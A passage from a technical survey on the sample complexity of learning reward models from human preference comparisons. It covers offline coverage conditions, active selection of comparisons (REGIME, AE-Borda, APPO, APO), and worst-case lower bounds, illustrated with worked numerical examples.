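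Splitting a ranking into pairs loses efficiency because the pairs are not independent. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs but has only 24 possible outcomes, so it carries at most 4.6 bits of information. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs and at most 18.5 bits. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, using whole rankings gave a smaller error than splitting them, and the difference was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

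### General reward functions

In practice, reward models are neural networks that also learn their features. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not vanish as T grows.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle. Their learner works with any class of reward functions that contains the true one. It keeps every function whose log-likelihood on the labels is within a fixed distance of the maximum, and this set replaces the ellipsoid. For each policy, it computes the advantage over a reference policy under every remaining function and takes the lowest value as the policy's score. It then selects the policy with the highest score. The reference policy serves the same purpose as v,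 which is needed because the labels give no information about the reward of a policy on its own.

To define coverage, Zhan and colleagues take a candidate reward function and compare two of its errors. One is its error in the average reward difference between the best policy and the reference policy. The other is its root-mean-square error in the reward differences of pairs drawn from the data distribution. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the former to the latter over the whole class, or zero if no ratio is positive. If some function is off by 0.1 on typical labelled pairs but overstates the reference policy's standing against the best policy by 1, the coefficient is at least 10. With probability at least 1 − δ,

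gap ≤ (a constant) × coverage × κ√(ln(N/δ)/T).

Here N is the size of the class, roughly the number of functions needed to approximate all the others to within 1/T. For a list of 1,000 candidate reward functions, ln N is at most 6.9. For linear rewards, ln N is about d times a logarithm. If the learner measures the second error on the labelled pairs, the coefficient is then at most c, and the bound matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

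Finding the best policy under the worst remaining reward function is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood condition with a penalty term. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm with a guarantee for general function classes. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model pessimistic, then trains the policy on it without a penalty for departing from the starting model. Its guarantee uses Zhan and colleagues' coefficient and covers policies that draw several responses from a base model and keep one.

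The usual RLHF procedure already includes a rough form of pessimism, a penalty for departing from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues argue that this penalty keeps the policy close to responses the data covers, and that their analysis gives a reason for using it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that when the penalty is part of the objective, even a learner that optimizes its estimate directly has a guarantee.

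### Weaker coverage for sequences of decisions

Coverage is harder to achieve when people compare whole trajectories. In the worst case, the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues is the square root of the largest ratio, over all trajectories, of a trajectory's frequency under the best policy to its frequency in the data. If the best policy's action at each of H steps is C times as common under that policy as in the data, this ratio can reach C^H, which is about 1.1 trillion when C = 2 and H = 40.

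Zhan and colleagues prove that a much easier requirement, that the data contains each single step of the best policy often enough, can be insufficient even if the reward is a sum over the steps. For some problems with per-step ratios of at most C, every method has a gap of order min(C − 1, 1), no matter how many comparisons it uses.

A simple task illustrates the difficulty. A robot goes left or right at each of two steps, and the dataset contains only the trajectories left-left and right-right, in equal numbers. Each direction appears half the time at each step, so the per-step ratio is 2. In one case, going left first and going right second each earn 1, and the other moves earn nothing. The best trajectory is then left-right, with a reward of 2. In the other case, going right first and going left second each earn 1, so the best trajectory is right-left. Both trajectories in the data earn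 1 in either case, so the labels are coin flips that give no information about which case holds. Any trajectory the learner picks falls short by at least 1 in one of the two cases.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find conditions under which per-step coverage of the best policy is enough. They assume that the reward is a sum over steps and that the policy that generated the data picks each action from the current state alone. The robot's second move always copied its first, and such a policy can do this only if the state records the first move. The data then never shows the robot going right from a state that records a left move, so per-step coverage fails as well. They also assume completeness, meaning that if the learner plans one step back from any function in its class of value estimates, the result must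 be close to a function in the class.

Under these assumptions, their pessimistic algorithm has a gap of order

H²√(C/T),

up to logarithms and constants that depend on the preference model. The number of comparisons needed for a given gap then grows with H⁴C, which is about 5 million for C = 2 and 40 steps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the omitted constants would include κ, which can grow exponentially with H, as it does in duels between trajectories.

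Ren and Xie show that the factor H² is unavoidable when each trajectory comes with a noisy numerical score for its total reward. Their problems have only two actions and no randomness in how states change, so the factor comes entirely from compressing H rewards into one score. If rewards don't add up and a trajectory instead counts as a success only when every step succeeds, as with a proof that a single wrong step invalidates, any method may need on the order of 2^H scored trajectories, even with good per-step coverage.

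People can also compare single actions within a sequence, judging each by the total reward it would lead to if the best policy took over afterwards. Zhu and colleagues point out that pessimism is hard to apply to such labels, because they reflect the best policy's future rewards and the learner would need lower limits for every other policy too. Zhan and colleagues instead use the greedy policy and assume that the best policy seldom reaches states where another action is almost as good as the best one. The data must then cover the states the best policy visits and the actions it takes there, and one of the two actions in each comparison must come from the full range of available actions. The reward bound here applies to the advantage of one action over another, which can be much smaller than a whole trajectory's reward, so κ can be much smaller too.

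## 2023 and early 2024: the first bounds for learners that choose their comparisons

With a fixed set of comparisons, the guarantee depends on how well the data covers the best policy. A learner that chooses what to compare can create that coverage. In 2023 and early 2024, several groups bounded how many human comparisons such a learner needs.

### Planning every comparison before asking for labels

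The design matrix depends on which pairs the learner compares, not on the answers, so the learner can work out in advance how well a set of comparisons would measure each direction. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) used this fact for tasks of H steps in which people compare whole trajectories.

The paper's algorithm, REGIME, first explores without labels until it has a good model of how actions change the state. It uses this model to predict φ̄(π), the average feature vector of the trajectories that a policy π produces. It then finds the two policies whose difference in φ̄ has the largest uncertainty, adds that difference to the design matrix as if the comparison had already taken place, and repeats this T times. After choosing all T pairs of policies, it runs them and sends the resulting T pairs of trajectories to the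 labellers. Finally, it fits the reward by maximum likelihood and returns the greedy policy.

Adding a comparison to the design matrix never raises any uncertainty, so the largest uncertainty can only fall from one selection to the next. As with MaxInP, the uncertainties of the selected pairs add up to at most order √(dT), apart from logarithms. The last one is no larger than their average, √(d/T), and every other pair of policies is at least as well measured as that one. The error in an estimated reward difference is of order κ√d times its uncertainty, so

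average gap = Õ(κd/√T),

where the average is over starting states. Put the other way round, a gap of ε takes Õ(κ²d²/ε²) labels. In the terms of the fixed-data bound, REGIME keeps the coverage coefficient of every policy at about √d or below, which is why the greedy policy is good enough here and the learner can do without pessimism.

The number of labels REGIME needs does not depend on how complicated the environment is. According to Zhan and colleagues, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, which asks for a label after every pair of runs, needs about (N²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² labels for N states and A actions. REGIME needs as many runs but only κ²d²/ε² labels. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 features and κ = 9.5, it uses about 110 times fewer labels. If κ is 405, the shared κ²d² term dominates and REGIME uses only about 6% fewer. Both counts leave out the task length H, and REGIME's full bound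 grows with H⁵.

Since the labellers receive everything in one batch, nobody has to wait while the learner explores, and developers can reuse the same trajectories to learn several reward functions. But REGIME cannot use early answers to choose later questions. Even if the first thousand labels show that a group of policies is poor, it uses some of the remaining labels to distinguish between them. It also has no control over where its trajectories start, and the two in a pair can start in different states. For a language model, this would mean asking a person to compare responses to different prompts.

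Because κ can grow exponentially with the length of a trajectory, Zhan and colleagues also give a version of REGIME that uses comparisons of single actions. If no single wrong action lowers the expected total reward by more than 2, κ for this version is about 9.5, no matter how long the task is.

### Comparing an action with a random opponent

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, let the learner choose the context as well. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, selects a context x and one action a, and draws the opponent a' uniformly at random from the available actions. The label is then a noisy measurement of the action's average win rate,

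f(x,a) = the average of σ(r(x,a) − r(x,a')) over all a'.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the action with the highest reward also has the highest average win rate. The learner can therefore estimate f by ordinary regression, as if each label were a numerical score for a single action.

The regression gives an upper and a lower limit on f for every action. In each context, the learner subtracts the highest lower limit from the highest upper limit. The difference is how much average win rate it might be giving up there. The learner selects the context with the largest difference, then the action with the highest upper limit in that context. The final policy picks the action whose lower limit was the highest across all rounds.

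This choice of context is what yields a guarantee for the worst context. In any round, the possible loss in every context is at most the possible loss in the selected one, which is at most the distance between the two limits of the selected action. That distance is of order √d times the action's uncertainty. Averaged over T rounds, the uncertainty is of order √(d/T), and the final policy does at least as well as the best round, so it gives up at most about d/√T of average win rate in any context. A loss of one unit of reward may show up as a loss of only 1/κ in average win rate, which brings in the factor κ:

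worst-context gap = O(κd ln T/√T).

Drawing the opponent at random can waste most of the labels. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 4.9 and nearly all others have a reward of 0. The two beat a typical opponent 99.33% and 99.26% of the time. For this difference to equal one standard error takes about 57,000 labels, whereas comparing the two responses directly takes about 400. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this problem makes the average win rate unsuitable for language models, since a random string of tokens loses to any sensible sentence.

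Their proof also requires the average win rate f to belong to the same class of functions as the reward. If the reward is linear in the features, f must be linear too, which it usually isn't because σ is curved. For example, three actions with rewards 0, 1 and 5 have average win rates of 0.26, 0.42 and 0.83, counting a duel with an identical action as half a win. The win rate rises by 0.16 over the first unit of reward but by only about 0.10 per unit over the next four.

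Das and colleagues point out that the assumption does hold if every combination of context and action has its own coordinate, but this makes d very large. With 1,000 prompts and 10 responses to each, d is 10,000, and the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many comparisons as it does for a model with 100 features. Das and colleagues instead propose a method that uses uncertainty to choose the context and both actions.

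More flexible classes of functions make the assumption easier to satisfy. Mehta and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions for each of several input counts and estimated the norms of f and the reward, the measure of complexity that their bound depends on. f had the smaller norm in only 16% of cases with one action input and no context, in 89% with one action input and one context input, and in all cases with more inputs. But the bound for one popular flexible class, based on the squared-exponential kernel, replaces d ln T with (ln T)^(d+1), where d is now the number of inputs. For five inputs, (ln T)^6/√T falls below 1 only after nearly 10^20 comparisons.

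### Condorcet and Borda winners

AE-Borda takes its name from the Borda winner, the action with the highest average win rate against the other actions. The Condorcet winner is the action that beats every other action more than half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a single action has the highest reward, it is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner, because it beats every other action more than half the time and does better against each opponent than any other action would.

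Without an assumption of this kind, the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can differ. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, and B always beats C. A is the Condorcet winner, with an average win rate of 0.51. B wins 49% of its duels with A and all its duels with C, so its average is 0.745 and it is the Borda winner. No hidden rewards could produce these win rates under Bradley-Terry, because A's reward would have to exceed both B's and C's by the same 0.04. B and C would then have equal rewards, and B would beat C only half the time.

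Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) use an example of this form in *Sparse Dueling Bandits* to argue that the Borda winner is often the better choice. If the actions were T-shirt designs, A would narrowly beat every other design, while B would beat every design except A by a wide margin. B's advantage is also easier to detect. Its lead over A in average win rate equals one standard error after each has had about eight duels against random opponents, but it takes 2,500 duels between A and B for A's lead over B to equal one standard error.

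A Borda winner always exists, though several actions may tie for it. A Condorcet winner may not exist, because people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in a Microsoft dataset of web search results.

Das and colleagues criticise AE-Borda for being measured only against the Borda winner, which they call a weaker opponent. The example with A, B and C contradicts their claim that the Condorcet winner is always the Borda winner as well. Under Bradley-Terry the two winners are the same, so the criticism makes no difference there.

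Regret can be higher when the target is the Borda winner, however, because the learner must also compare actions with weak opponents. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) studies K fixed actions when preferences may change arbitrarily from round to round. If one action remains the Condorcet winner throughout, the regret against it is of order √(KT). Against the Borda winner, any method can have regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), so the average regret per round may fall only as T^(−1/3).

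### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

A developer may have millions of prompts but money for only a few thousand labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) analyses a learner that receives random contexts and decides for each whether to request a label. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) had used a similar rule, under which the learner requests a label only when the preference between two trajectories is uncertain enough.

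In each round, Ji and colleagues' algorithm, APPO, draws one action at random as a baseline. It then gives every action an optimistic score, equal to its estimated advantage over the baseline plus a margin of error, and selects the action with the highest score. If the uncertainty for this pair of actions is at most a threshold Γ, APPO uses the selected action without requesting a label. Otherwise, it requests a human label comparing the two and updates its estimate. Regret counts only the selected action, since the baseline is used only for comparison.

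The guarantee assumes that in every context, every suboptimal action is worse than the best by at least a margin Δ. Let β, which is of order κ√d, be the factor that turns an uncertainty into a margin of error. The selected action's score is at least as high as the best action's, and it overstates the selected action's true advantage by at most 2β times the uncertainty of the pair. In a round without a label, that uncertainty is at most Γ, so the loss is at most 2βΓ. Ji and colleagues set Γ so that 2βΓ is smaller than Δ. Since every suboptimal action has a loss of at least Δ, the selected action must be the best one, and the round adds no regret.

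The number of labels is limited because each one measures a pair whose uncertainty exceeds Γ. The squares of these uncertainties add up to at most order d, apart from logarithms, so the learner can buy at most about d/Γ² labels. With Γ of order Δ/(κ√d), this gives

labels = Õ(κ²d²/Δ²) and regret = Õ(κ²d²/Δ),

however many rounds follow. Ji and colleagues state both bounds without κ, which they treat as a constant. With 10 features, κ = 9.5 and Δ = 0.1, the label bound is about 900,000, ignoring other constants. (In the 2024 version, the algorithm redraws the selected action from a gradually changing policy just before it buys a label. The new pair may be less uncertain than Γ, which the proof overlooks. The argument given here works if the learner labels the original pair.)

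APPO cannot request a particular context, but it can skip labeling familiar ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is about medicines, a pool of a million prompts contains about 1,000 of them, and the learner can reserve its labels for those. A learner that labels every prompt it sees would need a million labels to reach them all.

### Why a margin beats the 1/√T rate

For a single pair of actions, as in Zhu and colleagues' lower bound, learning is slowest on problems whose reward differences shrink in proportion to 1/√T. If every difference is at least Δ, such problems cannot occur once T is large enough.

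The slower rate would suggest the same label count that Ji and colleagues obtain. A worst-context gap of κd/√T falls to Δ when T reaches κ²d²/Δ². Below Δ the gap can only be zero, because any mistake produces a gap of at least Δ. The margin doesn't make the gap shrink faster before that point, but it lets the learner stop requesting labels afterwards.

For K fixed actions, Akash and colleagues prove that regret with a margin is of order Σ ln T/Δ_i, where Δ_i is how far the best action's chance of beating action i exceeds one half, and that no method can do better in general. This lower bound grows with T, whereas Ji and colleagues' bound does not, because theirs holds only with probability 1 − δ. In the remaining cases, the learner may stop asking while it is still wrong and lose reward in every later round. To keep the expected regret low over a long run, the learner has to make δ smaller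 as T grows, which brings the logarithm of T back into the bound.

### How strong the assumption is

The margin must hold in every context, so the closest decision sets Δ. Suppose each prompt has two responses and the better one leads by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among 1,000 prompts, the smallest lead is about 0.001 on average, which makes 1/Δ² about a million. With a million prompts, 1/Δ² is about a trillion. Language models can also produce many responses that differ only by a comma or a synonym. The definition of Δ ignores exact ties, but near-ties like these make Δ tiny.

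Setting the threshold also requires knowing Δ. If the guess is half the true value, the bound on labels is four times as large. If the guess is too high, the learner may stop requesting labels while it still makes mistakes, and these continue for as long as it runs. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but each trial may require its own labels.

A weaker condition requires a clear best action in most contexts instead of all of them. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) obtains sharper bounds on regret under a condition of this kind. With the uniform leads above, for example, a learner that estimates every reward difference to within ε can choose wrongly only on prompts where the lead is below ε. These make up a share ε of all prompts, and the learner loses less than ε on each, so the average gap is below ε². When ε shrinks as 1/√T, the average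 gap shrinks as 1/T. At ε = 0.01 the average gap is below 0.0001, though the learner can still lose almost 0.01 on a single prompt.

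## 2024 to 2025: where random prompts fail, and what no method can beat

Most RLHF projects pick the prompts they send to labellers at random from a pool. Das and colleagues proved in the 2024 version of their paper that this can leave a policy with a large gap that more labels barely reduce. The 2025 version, published at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, added a lower bound on the gap of order d/√T that holds for every way of choosing comparisons. Both results are for the worst-context gap.

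### One odd prompt in 10,000

The example of random sampling failing has N prompts, two features and two responses per prompt, a and a'. Response a is always the better one. On N − 1 of the prompts, the difference vector is (1, 0). On the remaining prompt, it is

z_b = (−1/2, √3/2),

which has the same length but points 120 degrees away. The true parameter lies halfway between the two directions and has length α:

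θ* = α(1/2, √3/2).

This makes a better than a' by α/2 on every prompt.

Suppose the first feature is thoroughness and the second is how clearly a response warns about dangerous drug combinations. On the common prompts, the responses differ only in thoroughness, and people prefer the more thorough one. The odd prompt is about medicines, and its better response is half a unit less thorough but warns much more clearly.

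The learner draws T prompts at random, gets one label for each, fits θ by maximum likelihood among parameters of length at most α, and uses the greedy policy. Suppose it never draws the odd prompt and response a wins every comparison. The likelihood is then highest when the first weight is as large as possible, so the estimate is (α, 0), with no weight on warnings. This estimate ranks the responses to every common prompt correctly. On the odd prompt, it scores a lower than a' by α/2, so the policy picks a' and loses α/2.

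Das and colleagues choose α = 2 ln(N − 1), so that a loses any single comparison with probability 1/N. The chance of drawing only common prompts is (1 − 1/N)^T, and so is the chance that a then wins every time. Both happen with probability

(1 − 1/N)^(2T) ≥ 1 − 2T/N.

The paper includes no numerical example, but with N = 10,000 and T = 100, its formulas give a probability of at least 0.98, an α of about 18.4 and a gap of about 9.2. On the odd prompt, the policy picks a response that would lose 9,999 out of 10,000 comparisons.

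A learner that chooses its prompts can solve this problem with two labels (this calculation, too, is not in the paper). The features are known in advance, so the learner can identify the odd prompt before requesting any labels. It then requests one label for that prompt and one for a common prompt. With probability 0.9998, a wins both comparisons, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is then exactly θ*, by symmetry. A learner that draws prompts at random needs about 6,900 labels to have an even chance of seeing the odd prompt.

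### What the failure depends on

Further arithmetic, also not in the paper, shows that the choice of estimator does not matter in this example, because the labels lack the necessary information. In the four-action example from 2023, by contrast, a pessimistic learner could succeed on data from which the greedy policy failed. Consider a second possible parameter, α(1/2, −√3/2). On the common prompts, a is still better by α/2, so the labels have the same distribution as before. On the odd prompt, however, a' is better by α. A learner that has never asked about the odd prompt cannot tell which parameter is true. If it picks a, it may lose α, and if it picks a', it may lose α/2. It minimizes its worst-case expected loss by picking a with probability one third, which gives an expected loss of α/3 under either parameter.

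This argument works for any α, so rewards do not have to grow with ln N. With α = 3, N = 10,000 and T = 100, every learner that draws prompts at random has an expected worst-context gap of about 1 under one of the two parameters. The published proof does need rewards to grow, because it uses large rewards to make it unlikely that *a* loses a comparison. After even one loss among 100 comparisons, a range of values for the second weight fits the labels equally well, and some rank the odd prompt correctly. If S = 5, setting α = 2 ln(N − 1) allows at most 13 prompts, and T must be even smaller.

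The failure also requires a budget T that is small compared with the number of prompts N. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of missing the one unusual prompt falls from 99% at T = 100 to 37% at T = 10,000 and 0.7% at T = 50,000. Das and colleagues write that random sampling may not improve as the budget grows, but this holds only while T is well below N. In their 2024 version, they dismiss larger budgets as trivial because the learner could then label every prompt. That is true in this example, where one label almost always identifies the better response. But in general, one noisy label does not settle which response is better, and a learner that draws prompts at random may still miss some when T = N.

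For a fixed pool of N prompts, random sampling eventually reaches the usual rate of 1/√T. But only about T/N labels go to the odd prompt, so the learner needs N times as many labels as one that asks about that prompt every time.

Random sampling has no such handicap when the pool covers every direction well. Suppose difference vectors have length at most 1, and for every direction, the average squared component of a randomly drawn difference vector is at least μ. Once T is well above (ln d)/μ, the design matrix measures each direction about as well as μT labels devoted to that direction alone. By the error bound for fixed data, the greedy policy's worst-context gap is then of order

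κ√(d/(μT)).

If the vectors are spread evenly, μ is 1/d and the gap is of order κd/√T, the same as for REGIME, which plans all its comparisons. In the example with the odd prompt, μ is only about 1/13,000.

The same issue arises with responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a learner drawing its data only from the starting model may need at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach a gap of ε, where C is larger when that model covers good responses poorly. After T comparisons, the gap can therefore still be on the order of √(C/T), so poor coverage raises the constant in front of 1/√T, as in Zhu and colleagues' lower bound for fixed data.

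### Worst prompt or average prompt

The same policy looks excellent by its average gap, which is about 0.0009 because the policy loses 9.2 on only one prompt in 10,000. With a pool of a million prompts, the worst-context gap in this example rises to 13.8 and the average gap falls to about 0.00001.

More generally, suppose a type of prompt makes up a share p of the pool, and a learner that never sees it loses G on each such prompt. The expected contribution to the average gap is pG(1 − p)^T, which is at most about 0.37G/T for any p and so falls faster than 1/√T. Missing a type of prompt can therefore make the worst-context gap large while adding little to the average gap.

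Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also measure the shortfall in the worst context. They want a guarantee that holds for any set of prompts because, they argue, assumptions about how the features of a language model's responses are distributed are hard to justify. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticises this measure because it depends only on the worst context and doesn't account for how difficult the particular problem is. That paper assumes a positive margin between the responses in every pair and derives a number of labels that depends on the actual reward differences.

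The right measure depends on how much harm rare mistakes do. If the rare prompt asks whether two drugs are safe together, an average gap of 0.0009 poorly describes the harm the policy could do. If it asks for a limerick, the average is probably good enough. Developers can add prompts of a type they know matters, so choosing prompts by their features is most useful for the types nobody thought of.

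### A limit for every strategy

A learner that chooses its prompts can avoid the problem with the odd prompt. To find out how well such a learner can do, Das and colleagues construct a problem that is hard for every strategy, including those that use all earlier labels to choose each comparison.

An action in this problem is a list of d numbers, each either 1/2 or −1/2. The actions are the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube, and all of them are available in every context. An action's features are its own entries. Each entry of θ* is either 1/√T or −1/√T, and the learner does not know which. The best action has the same signs as θ*. Each wrong sign lowers the reward from that coordinate from 1/(2√T) to −1/(2√T), a loss of 1/√T.

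We must still show that T labels cannot reveal most of the signs. If two parameters θ and θ' differ only in the sign of coordinate i, the reward differences zᵀθ and zᵀθ' are at most 2/√T apart, because the entries of a difference vector z lie between −1 and 1. The two parameters therefore predict nearly the same chance of winning for any comparison.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the data. For one Bradley-Terry label, it is at most one eighth of the squared distance between the two reward differences, which is

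(1/8)(2/√T)² = 1/(2T).

Over T labels, these add up to at most 1/2. The limit of 1/(2T) per label holds for every comparison, so using earlier labels to choose later comparisons cannot raise the total above 1/2.

By a standard inequality, the chance of getting sign i wrong under θ plus the chance of getting it wrong under θ' is at least

(1/2)e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.30.

At least one of the two chances is therefore 0.15 or more. For each coordinate, all 2^d parameters can be paired up in this way. Averaged over all parameters, every sign is wrong with probability at least 0.15, so the expected number of wrong signs is at least 0.15d. Some parameter must be at least as bad as the average. Since each wrong sign costs 1/√T, the expected gap for that parameter is at least

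0.15d/√T.

Every context has the same actions and rewards, so the argument also applies to the average gap. This limit therefore holds for both measures, unlike the failure of random prompts.

### Checking the constant

Das and colleagues' proof sketch ends with a constant twice as large, about 0.30. They first count the loss from a wrong sign as 1/√T, but in the last line they count it as 2/√T. The smaller value is correct for entries of ±1/2. The mistake does not affect the order of the bound.

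Using Pinsker's inequality instead gives a better constant than the corrected one (this calculation and the next are not in the paper). Because the KL divergence is at most 1/2, the two error probabilities add up to at least 1/2. Each sign is then wrong at least a quarter of the time on average, and the gap is at least 0.25d/√T. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the gap is at least 0.25, while the worst action loses 1.

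There is little room to improve this. Suppose the learner always compares a randomly chosen corner of the cube with the opposite corner. Each label then provides information about all d weights. If T is much larger than d, each estimated weight has a standard error of about 2/√T, so a weight of 1/√T gets the wrong sign about 31% of the time. The expected gap is 0.31d/√T, at most a quarter larger than the smallest gap any strategy could achieve. In this problem, random comparisons are almost as good as the best ones because they measure every direction equally well.

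### Fitting the usual assumptions

The actions in this example have features of norm √d/2, or 5 when there are 100 features. Most upper bounds, including Das and colleagues' own, assume that features have norm at most 1 and that θ* has norm at most S. To compare the bounds, one can divide the features by √d/2 and multiply θ* by the same number. (The paper does not do this, and the arithmetic in the rest of this subsection is likewise not in it.) All rewards stay the same, so the lower bound does too. The new parameter has norm d/(2√T), which is at most S if

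T ≥ d²/(4S²).

With 100 features, this requires 2,500 comparisons when S = 1 but only 100 when S = 5.

For smaller budgets, the same argument with weights as large as S allows gives a gap of at least S/2. When S = 1, no method can therefore guarantee a gap below 0.5 with fewer than 2,500 comparisons for 100 features, or fewer than a million for 2,000 features.

Das and colleagues also assume for their upper bound that the entries of θ* sum to zero, which most parameters in the example violate. Replacing each feature and its weight with two copies of opposite sign, all divided by √2, makes the weights sum to zero without changing rewards or norms. This doubles the number of features, so the constant halves when the bound is written in terms of the new d.

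The number of actions is a more serious limitation. With 100 features, the cube has about 10^30 corners, and each is an available response to every prompt. A developer usually has a finite pool of responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses an error bound for the reward difference of a single pair that avoids the factor √d in the radius of the confidence ellipsoid. It applies when the learner fixes its comparisons in advance and measures all relevant directions sufficiently well. For a pool of L pairs and a large enough budget, it implies a gap of order

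√(κd ln L/T),

provided the learner spreads its comparisons so that it measures all pairs about equally well. With 100 features and a million pairs, √(d ln L) is about 37, compared with 100 for d. Like the regret bounds for K actions, this is consistent with the lower bound, since ln L is of order d for the corners of a cube.

The hardest parameter changes with T, just as the hardest reward difference does for a single pair of actions. If θ* is fixed and every context has a clear best action, the gap can eventually fall much faster.

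### What was new, and what is still missing

Zhu and colleagues proved a lower bound for fixed datasets in 2023. In October 2024, Scheid and colleagues announced a lower bound for the worst-context gap. It matches, up to constants and logarithms, the upper bound for their method, which chooses all its pairs before collecting any labels. Das and colleagues describe their own bound as the first theoretical lower limit on how well RLHF algorithms can do, but it appears in the conference version of their paper and not in the 2024 version, which contains only the result about random prompts. Their advance is a direct proof that covers learners who choose comparisons as the labels arrive.

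Das and colleagues' lower bound, like Zhu and colleagues', does not contain κ, because no two rewards in the example differ by more than d/√T. Das and colleagues also give an algorithm with a gap of order d√(κ/T). They conjecture that the lower bound can be raised to match it, reasoning that the gap measures a loss in reward rather than in the probability of winning.

### If labels do not carry over between responses

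The rate d/√T depends on shared features, which let the learner use a label on one pair of responses to judge another pair. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a model without shared features. Each response's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For each prompt, each response is a candidate with probability p. The learner chooses the T pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or which responses will be candidates.

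T comparisons involve at most 2T different responses, and on average at most 2pT of these are candidates for a given prompt. The labels provide no information about the others. At best, the learner can pick the candidate with the highest reward among those it has compared. The highest of n independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most s√(2 ln n) on average, and a similar calculation for a random number of candidates gives

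average gain over a policy that ignores rewards ≤ s√(2 ln(1 + 2pT)).

If s = 1 and p = 0.01, this is 3.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 for a million. The limit applies even if labellers never make mistakes. It grows at the right rate, because comparing all pairs in a group of about √(2T) responses achieves a gain that also grows as √(ln T), provided the policy may depart far enough from the starting model.

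Aouad and colleagues also tested this formula on language models. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of humans. Growth in the gain as √(ln T) fitted the results better than growth as T or √T. If the linear model with a fixed number of features were exactly right, the gain would instead level off at the best policy's gain, with a remaining gap of order 1/√T.

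## 2024 to 2025: asking about the most uncertain comparison

No choice of comparisons can reduce the worst-context gap below order d/√T. Das and colleagues also give an algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), whose gap matches this limit up to a factor of √κ and some logarithmic factors. In each round, APO requests a label for the comparison where its estimate of the reward difference is least precise.

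### One round of APO

APO starts with a pool of contexts, the available actions for each, and the estimate θ̂₁ = 0. In round t it already has t − 1 labels, and it takes three steps:

1. It fits θ̂ₜ to those labels by minimising the log-loss over parameters with norm at most S.
2. It forms the weighted design matrix Hₜ = λI + Σ σ'(zₛᵀθ̂ₜ) zₛzₛᵀ, where the sum runs over the comparisons labelled so far.
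3. It computes √(zᵀHₜ⁻¹z) for every pair of actions in every context and requests a label for the pair with the largest value.

After T labels, APO averages the estimates θ̂₁ to θ̂_T into a single parameter θ̄ and returns the greedy policy for θ̄.

The term λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, makes Hₜ invertible before the labels cover every direction. In the first round Hₜ equals λI, so APO begins with the longest difference vector in the pool. Afterwards, the weights σ' determine how much each earlier label counts. A comparison with an estimated reward difference of 0 has a weight of 1/4, while one with an estimated difference of 4 has a weight of about 1/57. If the pool contains two perpendicular directions, with reward differences of 0 and 4, APO gives the second about 14 times as many labels to become equally certain about both.

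MaxInP, the duelling algorithm from 2021, also selects the most uncertain pair, but it takes contexts as they arrive and discards actions that look inferior, whereas APO searches all contexts and keeps every action. APO is judged only on its final policy, so it can compare two bad responses if their features make the label informative. Scheid and colleagues give an example in which the two best responses have nearly the same features, so comparing them reveals little and a comparison with a worse response may reveal more.

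### From the selection rule to a bound

Take any context x, and let z be the feature vector of its best action minus that of the action APO's policy picks. The policy's loss in this context is zᵀθ*. Since the policy is greedy for θ̄, it cannot rate the best action above its own choice, so zᵀθ̄ ≤ 0. Subtracting this quantity from the loss can only increase it:

loss ≤ zᵀ(θ* − θ̄) = (1/T) Σ zᵀ(θ* − θ̂ₜ).

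The loss is therefore at most the average error that the T estimates make about this one pair.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality splits each error into two factors:

zᵀ(θ* − θ̂ₜ) ≤ √((θ* − θ̂ₜ)ᵀHₜ(θ* − θ̂ₜ)) × √(zᵀHₜ⁻¹z).

The first factor measures how far the estimate is from the truth, and the second is the uncertainty of the pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first factor is at most

ρ = CS^(3/2) √(d ln(ST/d) + ln(T/δ))

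in every round, where C is a fixed number. This is the radius of a confidence ellipsoid like the one Zhu and colleagues used for fixed data, except that it does not contain κ.

The selection rule takes care of the second factor. The pair with difference vector z was in the pool in every round, and APO always labelled the most uncertain pair. In round t, z was therefore no more uncertain than the labelled vector zₜ, which gives

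loss ≤ (ρ/T) Σ √(zₜᵀHₜ⁻¹zₜ).

The right-hand side no longer depends on x, so the bound holds for the worst context. A learner that cannot choose its prompts cannot use this step, because z may always have been more uncertain than any comparison it was able to label. The step also covers only contexts in the pool, so there is no guarantee for a new prompt with features unlike any in the pool.

### The elliptic potential lemma

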